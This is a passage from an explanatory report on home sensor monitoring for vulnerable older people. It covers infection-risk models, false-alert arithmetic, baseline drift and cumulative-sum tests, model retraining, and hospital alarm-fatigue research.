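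The researchers could use only a small part of the data to train or test the model. Clinicians had results for 258 urine samples from 64 people, and 81 of the samples were positive. The researchers gave the three days before and the three days after each sample the same label as the sample. This produced 1,752 labelled days, 6% of the total, with 534 positive and 1,218 negative.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measures and converts the sum into a probability, performed best of six methods, ahead of several more complex models. It used three consecutive days of data. Days scored higher when the person had had more previous infections, woke more often at night or had a faster night-time heart rate.

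Capstick and colleagues then divided the scores into green (up to 30%), amber (30% to 80%) and red (above 80%) bands. They calculated performance for all labelled days and then for green and red days only.

| Test data | Sensitivity, all days | Specificity, all days | Sensitivity, green and red only | Specificity, green and red only | Predictive value, green and red only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
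| Later days from the same group | 54.5% | 73.0% | 69.0% | 94.1% | 81.9% |
| People the model had not seen | 65.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 87.9% | 77.0% |

The predictive value would be much lower than 77% in daily use. The test data for unseen people contained 0.32 positive days for every negative one, so about a quarter of the days were positive. If 1 day in 100 were positive, a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 87.9% would give correct alerts on 0.75% of days and false alerts on 12%, so the predictive value would be about 6%.

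One day in 100 is an assumption, and the study's data suggest a somewhat higher figure. The 534 positive days made up 1.9% of all monitored days, which would raise the predictive value to about 11%, and untested infections would raise it further. Ordinary days may also be easier to classify than the negative days in the test, because many samples came from people whom staff or an earlier algorithm had already flagged for a possible infection. Even so, roughly nine out of ten red alerts would be false.

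The scores need the same correction. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting a probability when events become rarer, provided that positive and negative days look the same as before. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The model learned from data with 0.47 positive days per negative day, but if only 1 day in 100 is positive, there are 0.0101 positive days per negative day. Multiplying 4 by 0.0101/0.47 gives odds of 0.086, or a probability of about 8%. The true figure may be lower, because Capstick and colleagues found that the model overestimated risk.

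By the cost rule, 8% is a sensible threshold if missing an infection is about 12 times as bad as a needless check. That could well be true, but the check here is more burdensome than a phone call. Urine samples can be hard to get from someone with dementia or incontinence, and the quick dipstick test often gives false positives in older people.

#### What happens to the amber days

The researchers also ran the model on all participants between October and December 2022. Each person received an average of 0.25 green, 0.69 amber and 0.06 red results a day. At these rates, 1,000 homes would generate about 60 red alerts a day, which some services could manage, but also 690 amber results.

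The improved figures in the table exclude those amber days, so an infection that scores 60% counts as neither caught nor missed. If 10 of the 1,000 residents have an infection on a given day, and infected people fall into the amber band as often as everyone else, about 7 of the 10 would be amber, 2 red and 1 green. A service that acted only on red would find about 2 of the 10 that day, a sensitivity of 23% instead of 74.7%. If the model works, infected people should be red more often than this, but the published sensitivity does not show how often. An infection also lasts several days, so the model has more than one chance to detect it.

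The live figures put an upper limit on the predictive value, regardless of the test data. If 10 residents have an infection and the system sends 60 red alerts, at most 10 of those alerts, or one in six, can be correct, even if every infected resident is red.

### Reducing false alerts

#### Waiting

A system can delay an alert until the unusual behaviour has lasted for a set time. Tanaka and colleagues' wandering detector raised 45.9 false alarms a day when it responded to every signal. Ignoring signals shorter than 28 seconds cut this to 0.017 a day, and the detector still caught every simulated episode. The delay helped their detector for falls while walking less. Ignoring signals shorter than 16 seconds cut its false alarms from 0.09 to 0.02 a day, but two in three alarms were still false, and it still missed a quarter of the falls.

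For changes in routine, the equivalent is to wait for a second unusual day before sending an alert. If the example service flags 5% of ordinary days at random, two flags in a row will occur on 0.25% of them, and false alerts will fall from about 50 a day to 2 or 3. The service would catch 64% of events that last two days (0.8 × 0.8), but a day later, and it would miss all shorter events.

This calculation underestimates false alerts because unusual days tend to come in runs, as they did in Mou and colleagues' data. If 40% of flagged ordinary days are followed by another, the service will still send about 20 false alerts a day.

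Whether the delay matters depends on the event. The urinary infection model had a sensitivity of 64% both two days and four days before the urine test, so a day's wait might still leave time to act. However, part of that early warning may come from the count of past infections, which helps identify people at high risk but not the day an infection begins. A person lying on the floor needs help immediately, so an emergency rule should never wait for a second day.

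#### Combining measures

Another option is to send an alert only when several measures are flagged on the same day. With ten independent measures, each flagged on 5% of ordinary days, at least two are flagged on 8.6% of days and at least three on 1.2%. However, the system will miss an illness that shows in only one measure. Alternatively, the provider can keep sending an alert when any one measure is flagged, but widen the limits for each measure. To keep alerts to 5% of ordinary days, each measure can be flagged on only about 0.5% of them. For measures that follow a bell curve, this moves the limits from 2 to 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the system misses smaller changes.

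Agreement between measures is most useful when they describe different parts of one specific event. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) combined door, motion and bed sensors to detect people leaving home at night or leaving doors open. In 94 households over 365 nights, its rule sent 200 alerts, equivalent to about 6 a night in 1,000 homes. The researchers confirmed that 91.2% were night-time exits, a much higher success rate than a general search for unusual days would probably achieve. However, 14.9% were routine outings, and people who leave home at night do not always need help. The rule also would not detect that a resident is ill in bed.

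Information about the resident's plans can remove false alerts without making the system less sensitive on other days. One man in van Kasteren and colleagues' study ate lunch at a restaurant in his housing complex from Monday to Saturday, and on Sundays he was out from about 10am to 3pm for church and a family meal. Software given this schedule need not treat a silent lounge at one o'clock as a possible fall. But if he falls at home on a Sunday morning before leaving for church, the schedule will delay the alert until the afternoon unless the system first checks that the front door opened.

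#### Using risk bands

Bands let a provider match the response to the probability of infection, with a visit for red and something less intensive for amber. Capstick and colleagues suggest moving the limits as the care team's capacity changes. This makes the workload predictable, but raising the red limit because staff are short also leaves more infections in amber, so some residents get a lesser response even though they are just as ill.

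Before the service starts, the provider has to decide how staff will respond to an amber result. A phone call for each of 690 amber results a day would overwhelm most teams. If nobody acts on amber results, the service has in effect raised its threshold to the red limit, and it should count every infection in the amber band as missed when it reports its sensitivity.

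## Updating the baseline without hiding decline

Suppose a resident in the example service starts having her lunch delivered. She spends less time in the kitchen, and her daily activity settles 25 percentage points below its old level, though nothing is wrong. If the service sends an alert for any drop of more than 20 points and her baseline never changes, it will send alerts on most days for as long as the deliveries last. If the baseline is the average of the previous ten days, each new day pulls it down and the alerts stop after two days, whether she is having lunch delivered or has become too depressed to cook.

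A rolling baseline, which the software continuously recalculates from the most recent days, suppresses both kinds of alert. A reference baseline stays fixed at a known date until someone deliberately changes it, and it keeps producing both kinds. But an old baseline becomes wrong when there is drift, a lasting change in the resident, household, season or sensors.

Hospital managers have the same problem with performance figures. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) describes a fictional clinic that starts texting reminders to its patients, who had been missing an average of 20 appointments. When an analyst adds seven new weeks of data and recalculates the average and limits from everything, the average drops to 18.9 and the chart no longer shows the improvement. The chart shows it again when the analyst locks the limits at their old values. Months later, those locked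 limits cause the opposite error. Missed appointments have fallen to about 11 and begun to rise again, but they are still so far below the old average that the rise looks like success.

### Which changes should move the baseline

| Cause of drift | Typical sign | Change the reference baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Season or weather | Change follows the temperature | No, compare with days of similar weather |
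| New household routine | Lasting change from a known date | Yes, once someone has confirmed the cause |
| Moved, added or failing sensor | Change confined to one room or device | Repair the sensor, or reset only its measures |
| Short illness | A few unusual days | No |
| Recovery | Activity rises and stays up | Yes, so that a later loss is visible |
| Gradual illness or frailty | Slow fall, often in several measures | Only after an assessment, and keep the old baseline |

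NHS England and NHS Improvement advise against handling seasonal change in hospital data with separate summer and winter baselines, because the calendar month is a poor guide to the conditions that matter. The woman whose bathroom sensor fired more often in hot weather would have the same trouble in a hot week in spring, so her software should compare hot days with other hot days, whatever the season.

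Household changes can affect the baseline from the start. One woman in the study by van Kasteren and colleagues lost her husband around the time the sensors were installed, so her first weeks of data reflected recent bereavement. A baseline frozen then would make her recovery look abnormal. A man in the same study seemed to be ill for two days, when he missed his usual restaurant lunch and moved around much less in the kitchen and bedroom. Those two days should never enter a reference baseline, but they would make up a fifth of the data in a ten-day rolling baseline.

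Changes to equipment can look like changes in behaviour. Susnea, Dumitriu and colleagues (2019), in *Unobtrusive Monitoring the Daily Activity Routine of Elderly People Living Alone*, used records from a research home that gained nine motion sensors on 18 April 2014. When they compared later days with a reference week in March, the upgrade was obvious between 7 and 10am, because many of the new sensors were in the kitchen, but barely visible between midnight and 6am. They also warn that, in systems that track a resident's exact path, moving a piece of furniture could cause repeated false alerts. An ageing motion sensor is harder to spot, because as it misses more movements, its record looks much like that of a resident who is slowing down. A technician can tell the two apart by walking through the room and counting the signals.

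*Pilot Site Deployment of an IoT Solution* describes a deployment in Montpellier, France, that recorded both decline and recovery. Software detected changes 2 to 10 days after they occurred and reported them to geriatricians. One participant's activity fell in February, June and October 2017, and the family doctor confirmed worsening mobility. Another participant's activity fell in May, and nurses reported knee problems in June. After treatment, the participant's activity increased, with the software detecting changes in July and December. If the service had set a new baseline for this participant in June and kept it fixed, a later return to that poor state would have looked normal. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often the software was right.

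Software cannot yet sort these causes reliably by itself. *TRACE* (2026) presents a system that uses a resident's known routine to help recognise activities. When behaviour repeatedly fails to match that routine, the system cannot distinguish between lasting drift, temporary variation and its own recognition errors. The paper proposes updating the routine only from high-confidence results, so that mistakes do not become part of it. This would help with misread sensors, but it would not protect a resident whose decline the software measures correctly, because the software could record with high confidence that she is moving less each week and update her routine to match.

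### How a rolling baseline absorbs a decline

Suppose a resident's activity has been steady at 100% of its usual level, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 10 points. From day 1 it falls by 0.5 points a day, and reaches half its usual level on day 100. The system sends an alert when a day's activity is more than 20 points below the baseline. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the daily variation and holds the standard deviation at 10 points.

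A ten-day rolling baseline averages the previous ten days, which are on average (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 days old. Since activity falls by 0.5 points a day, today's value is 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 points below the baseline. Once all ten days are part of the decline, the gap stays at 2.75 points however far the resident's activity falls, and the system never sends an alert.

If the reference baseline dates from before the decline, the gap equals the total loss so far. The gap reaches 20 points on day 40 and exceeds 20 on day 41.

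For a rolling baseline of w days and a decline of r points a day, the gap settles at

gap = r × (w + 1)/2

An alert requires 0.5 × (w + 1)/2 > 20, so w must be more than 79 days. An 80-day window would first produce an alert on day 72, a month later than the reference baseline would. For a slower decline of 0.1 points a day, w would have to exceed 399 days, whereas the reference baseline would produce an alert on day 201.

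Some suppliers say their baseline "adapts continuously" but give no window length. Such a baseline may move a fixed fraction of the way towards each new day's value. The gap then settles at r divided by that fraction, so a buyer should ask what the fraction is. If the baseline moves a tenth of the way each day, the gap settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5 points, which is again far too small to cause an alert.

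Adding the daily variation back in does not fix the ten-day baseline. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 3% of days would pass the limit by chance before the decline began. During the decline, that share would rise to about 5% and stay there, a difference a responder would be unlikely to notice.

Recalculating the standard deviation from the same window makes the decline even harder to detect. In the 80-day window, the decline spreads out the values and raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 15 points. A limit set at two standard deviations then rises from 20 to about 31 points, while the gap remains about 20. Lengthening the window does not help, because the spread grows along with the gap. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend estimating the spread from the changes between consecutive points, which a slow trend hardly affects.

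Slides on in-home sensor research, published by the National Academies in the United States, report that a drop in walking speed of 5 centimetres per second over 7 days was associated with an 86% probability of a fall within the next three weeks. If the resident's speed then levelled off, a ten-day rolling baseline would match the slower speed after ten days, about halfway through the period of risk.

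### Adding up small drops

The reference baseline in the example took 41 days because the system judged each day separately. A cumulative sum test adds up evidence from successive days, so a small drop counts if it lasts. Each day the software calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + drop − k)

where S_t is today's running total, S_(t−1) is yesterday's, and the drop is how far today's activity is below the reference baseline. The allowance k is an amount the software subtracts every day, so that ordinary variation does not build up. If the total would fall below zero, the software sets it to zero. It sends an alert when the total exceeds a limit, h.

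With k = 5 and h = 40, the total stays at zero for the first ten days of the decline because the drop does not exceed 5 points. On day 11 the drop is 5.5 points and the total becomes 0.5. The total rises by 1 point to 1.5 on day 12 and by 1.5 points to 3 on day 13. It reaches 39 on day 22 and 45.5 on day 23, which triggers the alert.

| Method | First alert | Activity on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10-day rolling baseline | Never | – |
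| 80-day rolling baseline | Day 72 | 64% |
| 180-day rolling baseline | Day 46 | 77% |
| Reference baseline, one day at a time | Day 41 | 79.5% |
| Reference baseline, cumulative sum | Day 23 | 88.5% |

The best value of k is half the size of the change the provider wants to find, according to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures by Bourazas (2026). An allowance of 5 therefore suits a lasting drop of 10 points. Bourazas estimates that a change began on the day after the total was last zero. In the example, that is day 11, which is ten days late but still close enough for a relative to remember what was happening at the time.

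#### False alerts from the cumulative sum

Published tables state k and h in standard deviations, so the example's values become 0.5 and 4. For these settings, tables from the statistical software company SAS give an average of 335 days between false alerts when nothing has changed. In 1,000 homes, that is about 3 false alerts a day for each measure. The single-day limit of 20 points would produce about 23 a day if activity followed a bell curve. A provider that also wants to detect lasting increases, for instance in bathroom visits, must run a second total in the other direction. This shortens the average time between false alerts to 168 days, or about 6 false alerts a day across the 1,000 homes.

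These figures assume that one day's activity does not depend on the day before, but unusual days at home tend to come in runs. In Bourazas, a test with the same k and a slightly lower limit gave a false alert every 200 days on average when days were independent, but every 38 days when neighbouring days had a correlation of 0.5. If the example service were affected to the same degree, its false alerts would rise from 3 a day to about 16.

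The usual remedy is to predict each day from the one before and run the test on the prediction errors. This restores the false-alert rate but weakens the signal. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, the prediction already includes half of the previous day's drop, so a lasting drop of 10 points leaves an average error of only 5.

A short learning period adds another source of error. In a dice example from *Making data count*, an analyst resets the limits after only four points, and three later throws then look significant although nothing has changed. The cumulative sum has the same weakness. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows that when the test uses an average estimated from past data, the time between false alerts depends on the accuracy of that estimate. According to the SAS tables, a baseline that is 2.5 points too high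 in the example cuts this time from 335 days to 77. About one resident in six would have a baseline at least that much too high after 14 days of learning, compared with fewer than one in a hundred after 90 days. Both proportions assume that days are independent, so the real ones are probably higher.

A limit for single days is still useful alongside the cumulative sum. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a cumulative sum using k = 0.5 and h = 5 with a single-day limit of three standard deviations. For a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum took 10 days on average to detect the change, and the single-day limit took 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-day limit was slightly faster, at 2 days against 2.6. Running both tests covers sudden collapses in activity as well as slow declines, but produces more false alerts than running either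 alone.

### Finding the date of a change

Change-point methods divide a long record of past behaviour into periods in which it was roughly stable. For each possible division, the software squares each day's distance from the average of its period and adds up the squares. It then adds a penalty, β, for every dividing point and chooses the division with the lowest total.

For example, a resident makes 10, 10, 4 and 4 trips to the kitchen on four days. If the software treats the four days as one period, the average is 7 and the squared distances from it add up to 36. If it splits them into two periods of two days, the distances are zero and the total is just the penalty, β. The software therefore reports a change if β is less than 36. With a low penalty it reports many changes, some of them noise, and with a high one it reports few or none.

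*X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) applied this to 17 people in Milan with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence mostly intact. Sensors, smartwatches and sleep monitors had recorded them for 12 to 30 months. On clinicians' advice, the researchers required every period to last at least 90 days. They chose a penalty in a range where moderate adjustments barely changed the number of dividing points.

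Their software also groups similar days into routines and compares the routines before and after each change. In one example, a weekday routine that had covered about 69% of days disappeared, and Sunday steps fell from about 6,700 to 4,100. A language model writes a short summary of the comparison for the clinician. The summary is more useful than a single score for deciding whether to reset the baseline, because a doctor can ask the resident why she no longer goes out on weekdays.

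Eight of the participants had impairment caused by a neurodegenerative disease, and nine did not. The first group showed more changes in steps and stair-climbing, and several of them changed their cooking habits, compared with one person in the second group. The second group showed more changes in sleep. Civitarese and Bettini suggest that disease forced the first group to reorganise their activity but made their sleep less adaptable and so more stable. Both could be true, but if more change and less change can each be a sign of disease, a clinician cannot tell from a count of changes which group a new patient belongs to.

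Nobody had recorded when the participants' behaviour changed, so the study could not measure accuracy. The method works only on completed records. With a 90-day minimum, it cannot identify a new period until about three months after that period starts, by which time the resident in the example would have lost 45 points. It therefore suits a review every few months better than an alert. It also assumes flat periods with sudden steps between them, so it would split a steady decline into steps whose dates mean little.

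Vicini, Rudorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Plan-Agnostic Detection of Gait Speed Drifts Using Ambient Sensors*, tested a faster comparison for walking speed. Their software measures how long a resident takes to get from one sensor to another, and does not require the distance between them. For each pair of sensors, it selects the shortest time each day, then uses a statistical test to compare the latest week with the first week of monitoring. It reports a change if at least half of the pairs show a significant difference.

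The researchers tested the software on four simulated studio flats, in which the resident's speed dropped suddenly after 100 days. On average, the software flagged 66% of the days after the drop, and 99% of its flags were correct. An existing method that needs a floor plan flagged 70% and often detected the drop sooner, but only 79% of its flags were correct.

Results were worst for the smallest drops in walking speed, 0.1 metres per second. The average for these was 0.55 on a combined score of sensitivity and predictive value, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the largest drops. Clinicians widely treat a change of 0.1 metres per second as the smallest that matters to a patient, and it is twice the loss that the National Academies' slides linked to falls. The simulated residents walked at a constant speed and had no visitors, so detection would probably be harder in real homes.

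Vicini and colleagues say their method is not designed for gradual decline. They suggest that future work might choose the reference week with a rolling window, to avoid starting from a week that already contains a change. But a rolling window would hide slow decline, because each new reference week would include the resident's decline up to that point.

### Approving a reset

A service can keep both baselines for each resident. The rolling baseline is suited to finding unusual days because it adapts to lunch deliveries and new carers. A cumulative sum of deviations from the reference baseline is better suited to finding decline. The difference between the two averages is also worth showing to staff. On day 41 of the example, the ten-day rolling average would be almost 18 points below the reference, even though the rolling baseline had triggered no alert.

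The software may propose a new reference baseline, but a person authorised under the service's oversight rules should approve it. NHS England and NHS Improvement advise recalculating limits only if the change is statistically significant, has a known cause and has lasted long enough. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* also advises against freezing a baseline that already contains unusual variation.

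These tests are not strict enough for a vulnerable person. Advancing dementia is significant, has a known cause and lasts, so it would pass all of them. The tests lack a step that iSixSigma recommends for industrial processes, which is to fix a process that has got worse, if possible, and keep the old limits. For a resident, this means an assessment and any possible treatment before a reset. If the loss proves permanent, a reset is reasonable, because years of alerts about a known disability would not help anyone. The new baseline should then use only data from after the change.

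Successive resets can hide a large loss. If staff accept three falls of 15 points, each below the 20-point limit, the resident ends up at 55% of her original activity without a single-day alert. The approver should therefore compare the proposed baseline with both the first baseline and the latest one.

The record of a reset should include the date, the old and new values, the cause, the evidence for that cause and the name of the person who approved the reset. "Software update" is a poor reason unless someone has checked that the resident had not changed. If each of the 1,000 residents needs two decisions a year, and each decision takes 15 minutes, staff will spend 500 hours a year on them. A provider should budget for that time before promising that a person will approve every reset.

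Hospital stays and moves should always lead to a check. *Generating sensor data summaries to communicate change in elder's health status* (Alexander, Wilbik and colleagues, 2014) describes periods of restlessness after surgery that differed from the baseline. Nurses linked them in their notes to poorly controlled pain. A system that automatically learned a new baseline after discharge would have recorded the pain as normal. It is safer to keep the baseline from before admission, leave out the days in hospital, and wait until recovery has levelled off to decide whether to reset it.

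After a move, the old baseline is only partly usable. The system can still compare hours of sleep, but not walking times between rooms, because the distances have changed. It needs a new learning period, with fixed rules or regular calls in place until that period ends.

### Retraining the model

Some systems also contain a general model trained on many people, such as the one for urinary infections. Retraining it can change the alerts in every home at once, even if no resident's baseline has changed. Capstick and colleagues plan to train their model continually on new data, check it routinely against a test set, and monitor which measures influence its predictions most. This monitoring could reveal, for example, that a retrained model has begun to rely on a sensor that many homes have recently replaced.

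The test cases must stay out of the training data. They should include people who do not appear in that data at all, as well as later dates from people who do. Capstick and colleagues suspect that their model did worse on later dates because it had overfitted to individual participants, some of whom had an infection in one period and not in the other.

A provider can add its own test for decline by taking the records of residents who stayed well, subtracting 0.5 points a day, and counting how many days pass before the old and new models each raise an alert. It can also run both models on data from the same recent weeks to see whether the number of alerts has changed, because a threshold chosen for the old scores may not suit the new ones.

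If the old model caught 16 of 20 infections held back for testing and the new one catches 13, the new model may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance because the test set is so small. The provider should keep the old version running until more cases show whether the new one is worse, and keep a copy afterwards so that it can switch back.

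## Keeping people responsive to alerts

An alert protects a resident only if a responder acts on it. Hospital staff who hear many alarms that need no action may start to answer slowly or stop answering, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. Most research on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals and laboratories, where alarms are far more frequent than alerts in home care.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and counted 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires. A questionnaire can show that nurses feel worn down by alarms, but not how long a patient waited, so studies that timed responses are more useful to a care provider.

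### Laboratory experiments on false alarms

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave volunteers a tracking task and interrupted it with warnings. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses, so volunteers lost out when they stopped tracking to answer a false warning. They responded quickly when a high share of the warnings were true and slowly when the share was low. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that quick responses in that experiment were still more common than slow ones when 39% of warnings were true, but slow responses were more common at 25%.

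People may also leave some alarms unanswered. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested 138 students with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them answered roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

Probability matching would badly damage a home service. If responders in the example service answered only 14% of alerts, to match the predictive value, and could not tell which were real, they would reach about one of the 8 residents correctly flagged each day. The software would still flag 80% of real events, but responders would answer only 11% of all real events.

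Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in all. In one, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers in a simulated chemical plant. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. When only 10% of alarms were true, the students answered about 16% of them by the end. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

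Ignoring the alarms was sensible for the students because the rules made a missed fault no worse than a needless response. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). But if missing an event is 20 times as bad as a needless call, a relative would be wrong to ignore alerts that were right only 14% of the time.

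In another of the experiments, participants could check an alarm against the plant's data before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms, even though checking took time away from another task. The improvement held when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but it depended on how busy the participants were. A phone call to the resident is a similar check, so home responders may behave more like this group, at least when they have time to call and she answers.

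### Filming nurses in a children's hospital

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia slowed down in the same way. They filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 children, using up to six small cameras in each patient's room. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward.

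The researchers called an alarm actionable if it correctly showed the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions and 1.0% of those on the ward were actionable. Wrong readings were only part of the reason. On the ward, 87% of heart-rate alarms were correct, but none was actionable.

Bonafide and colleagues then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

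| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time taken to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response times roughly double on the ward and triple in intensive care. However, the observed ward median was lowest in the group with the most alarms. The slowdown in that group came from the slowest responses, with a quarter of alarms going unanswered for almost an hour or longer. The group contained only 58 alarms, so a few patients could have strongly influenced the result.

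Most alarms on the ward texted the nurse the room number and the word "monitor" but nothing about the patient's condition, so nurses had little help in deciding which alarms to answer first. If a home alert mentions that the person started the day later than usual, the responder at least knows what to ask about.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarises a 2017 study that filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. Nurses took 10.4 minutes or more to respond to half of all alarms, but answered the actionable ones in about a minute on average.

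Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, and response times rose slightly with each hour of a shift. The median response time was 6 minutes when no relatives were with the child and 12 minutes when they were. Nurses may have assumed that a parent would call them if something was wrong. That would be reasonable on a children's ward, but a resident who lives alone has nobody with her to call for help.

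### Nearly 400,000 alarms in Sweden

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms recorded automatically in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, often because a sensor had come loose. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones.

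Staff took one second longer to confirm a severe alarm for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, only 4.8 extra alarms an hour added a second. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at 5am to 350 in the afternoon. If the estimates hold over that range, the 250 extra alarms an hour would delay confirmation by about 2 seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for the others. Staff therefore seem to have prioritised the most urgent alarms, although they could confirm an alarm on a monitor without examining the patient.

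Johansson and colleagues also interviewed 20 staff. Almost all thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, though the nurse probably had final responsibility. One doctor said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might not react "because they think it's someone else problem". Similarly, if a home system sends one alert to three siblings, each could assume another will respond.

Several interviewees thought the beeping was especially hard on patients with dementia. Home systems that ring the resident before anyone else also put part of the burden of a false alert on her.

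### Fatigue or good judgement

None of these hospital studies assigned nurses at random to hear many alarms or few, so something other than the number of alarms may explain the slower responses. Sicker patients set off more alarms and also keep nurses busy in other rooms. The 2015 study was too small to adjust for workload or illness, and it sought out patients with high alarm rates. In Sweden, the number of alarms rose and fell with staffing, and the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones.

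A deeper objection is that nurses may be ranking alarms sensibly. A nurse who has just checked a restless baby with a loose sensor has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. The one-minute response to actionable alarms in 2017 supports this view, as do the Swedish figures for severe alarms. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct". Getty and colleagues judged their volunteers' strategies in the laboratory "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer.

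The 2017 result is reassuring but rests on only 50 actionable alarms. Delay endangered none of the 100 patients, but even with no harm in 50 independent cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%. The way researchers label alarms may also make the nurses' responses look better than they were. Under the 2015 definition, an alarm could count as actionable because it led to treatment, and a nurse who arrives within a minute may treat a problem that would have passed on its own within ten minutes. Ranking also does not readily explain why responses slowed during a shift, since the risk to patients presumably did not fall as the hours passed.

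Reports of deaths show that staff sometimes misjudge alarms. In a 2013 warning, The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, described a patient with a head injury whose alarms went unanswered for an hour. Staff came when another alarm showed that he had stopped breathing, but he already had irreversible brain damage and later died. The Joint Commission's database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, including 80 deaths. ECRI (2013), a patient safety organisation, noted that 94 of the 98 occurred in hospitals and that such events are under-reported. Among reports from June 2004 to December 2010, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found 187 that described a death and mentioned monitoring. It linked 35 of these deaths to alarm management.

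These counts establish that an unanswered alarm can be fatal. They do not show how often alarm fatigue kills, because nobody knows how many alarms staff answered correctly over the same periods, and an alarm-related death may result from a wrong setting or a broken device rather than fatigue.

Much of the delay in hospitals probably occurs because staff sensibly rank alerts. Even sensible ranking would put some people in home care at risk. If most of a resident's alerts are false, a sensible responder will expect the next one to be false and will be slow on the day the resident falls. The cause of the delay matters more for choosing a remedy. Rest and shorter shifts may help a tired responder, but a responder who has correctly learned that the alerts are unreliable will respond faster only if the alerts become more reliable or easier to check.

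### What alarm reduction has achieved

#### Individual limits

Hospitals often start with standard alarm limits that suit few patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies from intensive care. In one, staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15%, and alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. In another, alarms increased after staff set individual limits. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which alarm management had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

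Even after the 43% cut, most of a ward's alarms would be useless. If 1% of alarms are actionable, removing 43% of the others raises that share to only 1.7%. The cut could help a lot if nurses respond to the number of alarms, as the modelled times from Philadelphia suggest, but they would hardly notice it if they respond to the share that are true, as in the laboratory.

The same cut would help the example service more, raising the predictive value from 14% to 22%. However, a learned baseline already sets individual limits for each resident, so a home provider probably already has much of this benefit.

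#### Short delays

Many hospital alarms end before anyone could reach the patient. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms from pulse and blood oxygen monitors in a newborn unit in Kenya, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced all of these short alarms, but every other alarm would have sounded 30 seconds later. The count does not show whether any of the short alarms needed action.

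#### Fewer measures

Staff can also stop unnecessary monitoring. Some of the Swedish staff thought that inexperienced teams put more patients on monitors without considering why. The CEASE bundle, a checklist for nurses, includes checking whether each patient needs monitoring, changing electrodes daily and setting individual limits. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which total alarms fell by 31% after the bundle was introduced. That figure does not separate the effect of monitoring less from that of the other steps.

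If the home system with ten independent measures checked only five of them, the share of ordinary days with at least one flag would fall from 40% to 23%. The provider can look for measures to drop among those whose alerts have never led to action, but it should keep those meant for rare emergencies.

#### Training and reminders

Training has raised nurses' confidence more clearly than it has changed their behaviour. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two intensive care units in Israel that trained nurses to set alarm limits, a job previously reserved for doctors. Afterwards, 90% of nurses in the children's unit and 75% in the adult unit felt more confident about setting limits. The share of alarms that drew any response, even a glance towards the monitor, rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the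 adult unit. The observers recorded 435 alarms before the change and 288 after, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 4-point rise.

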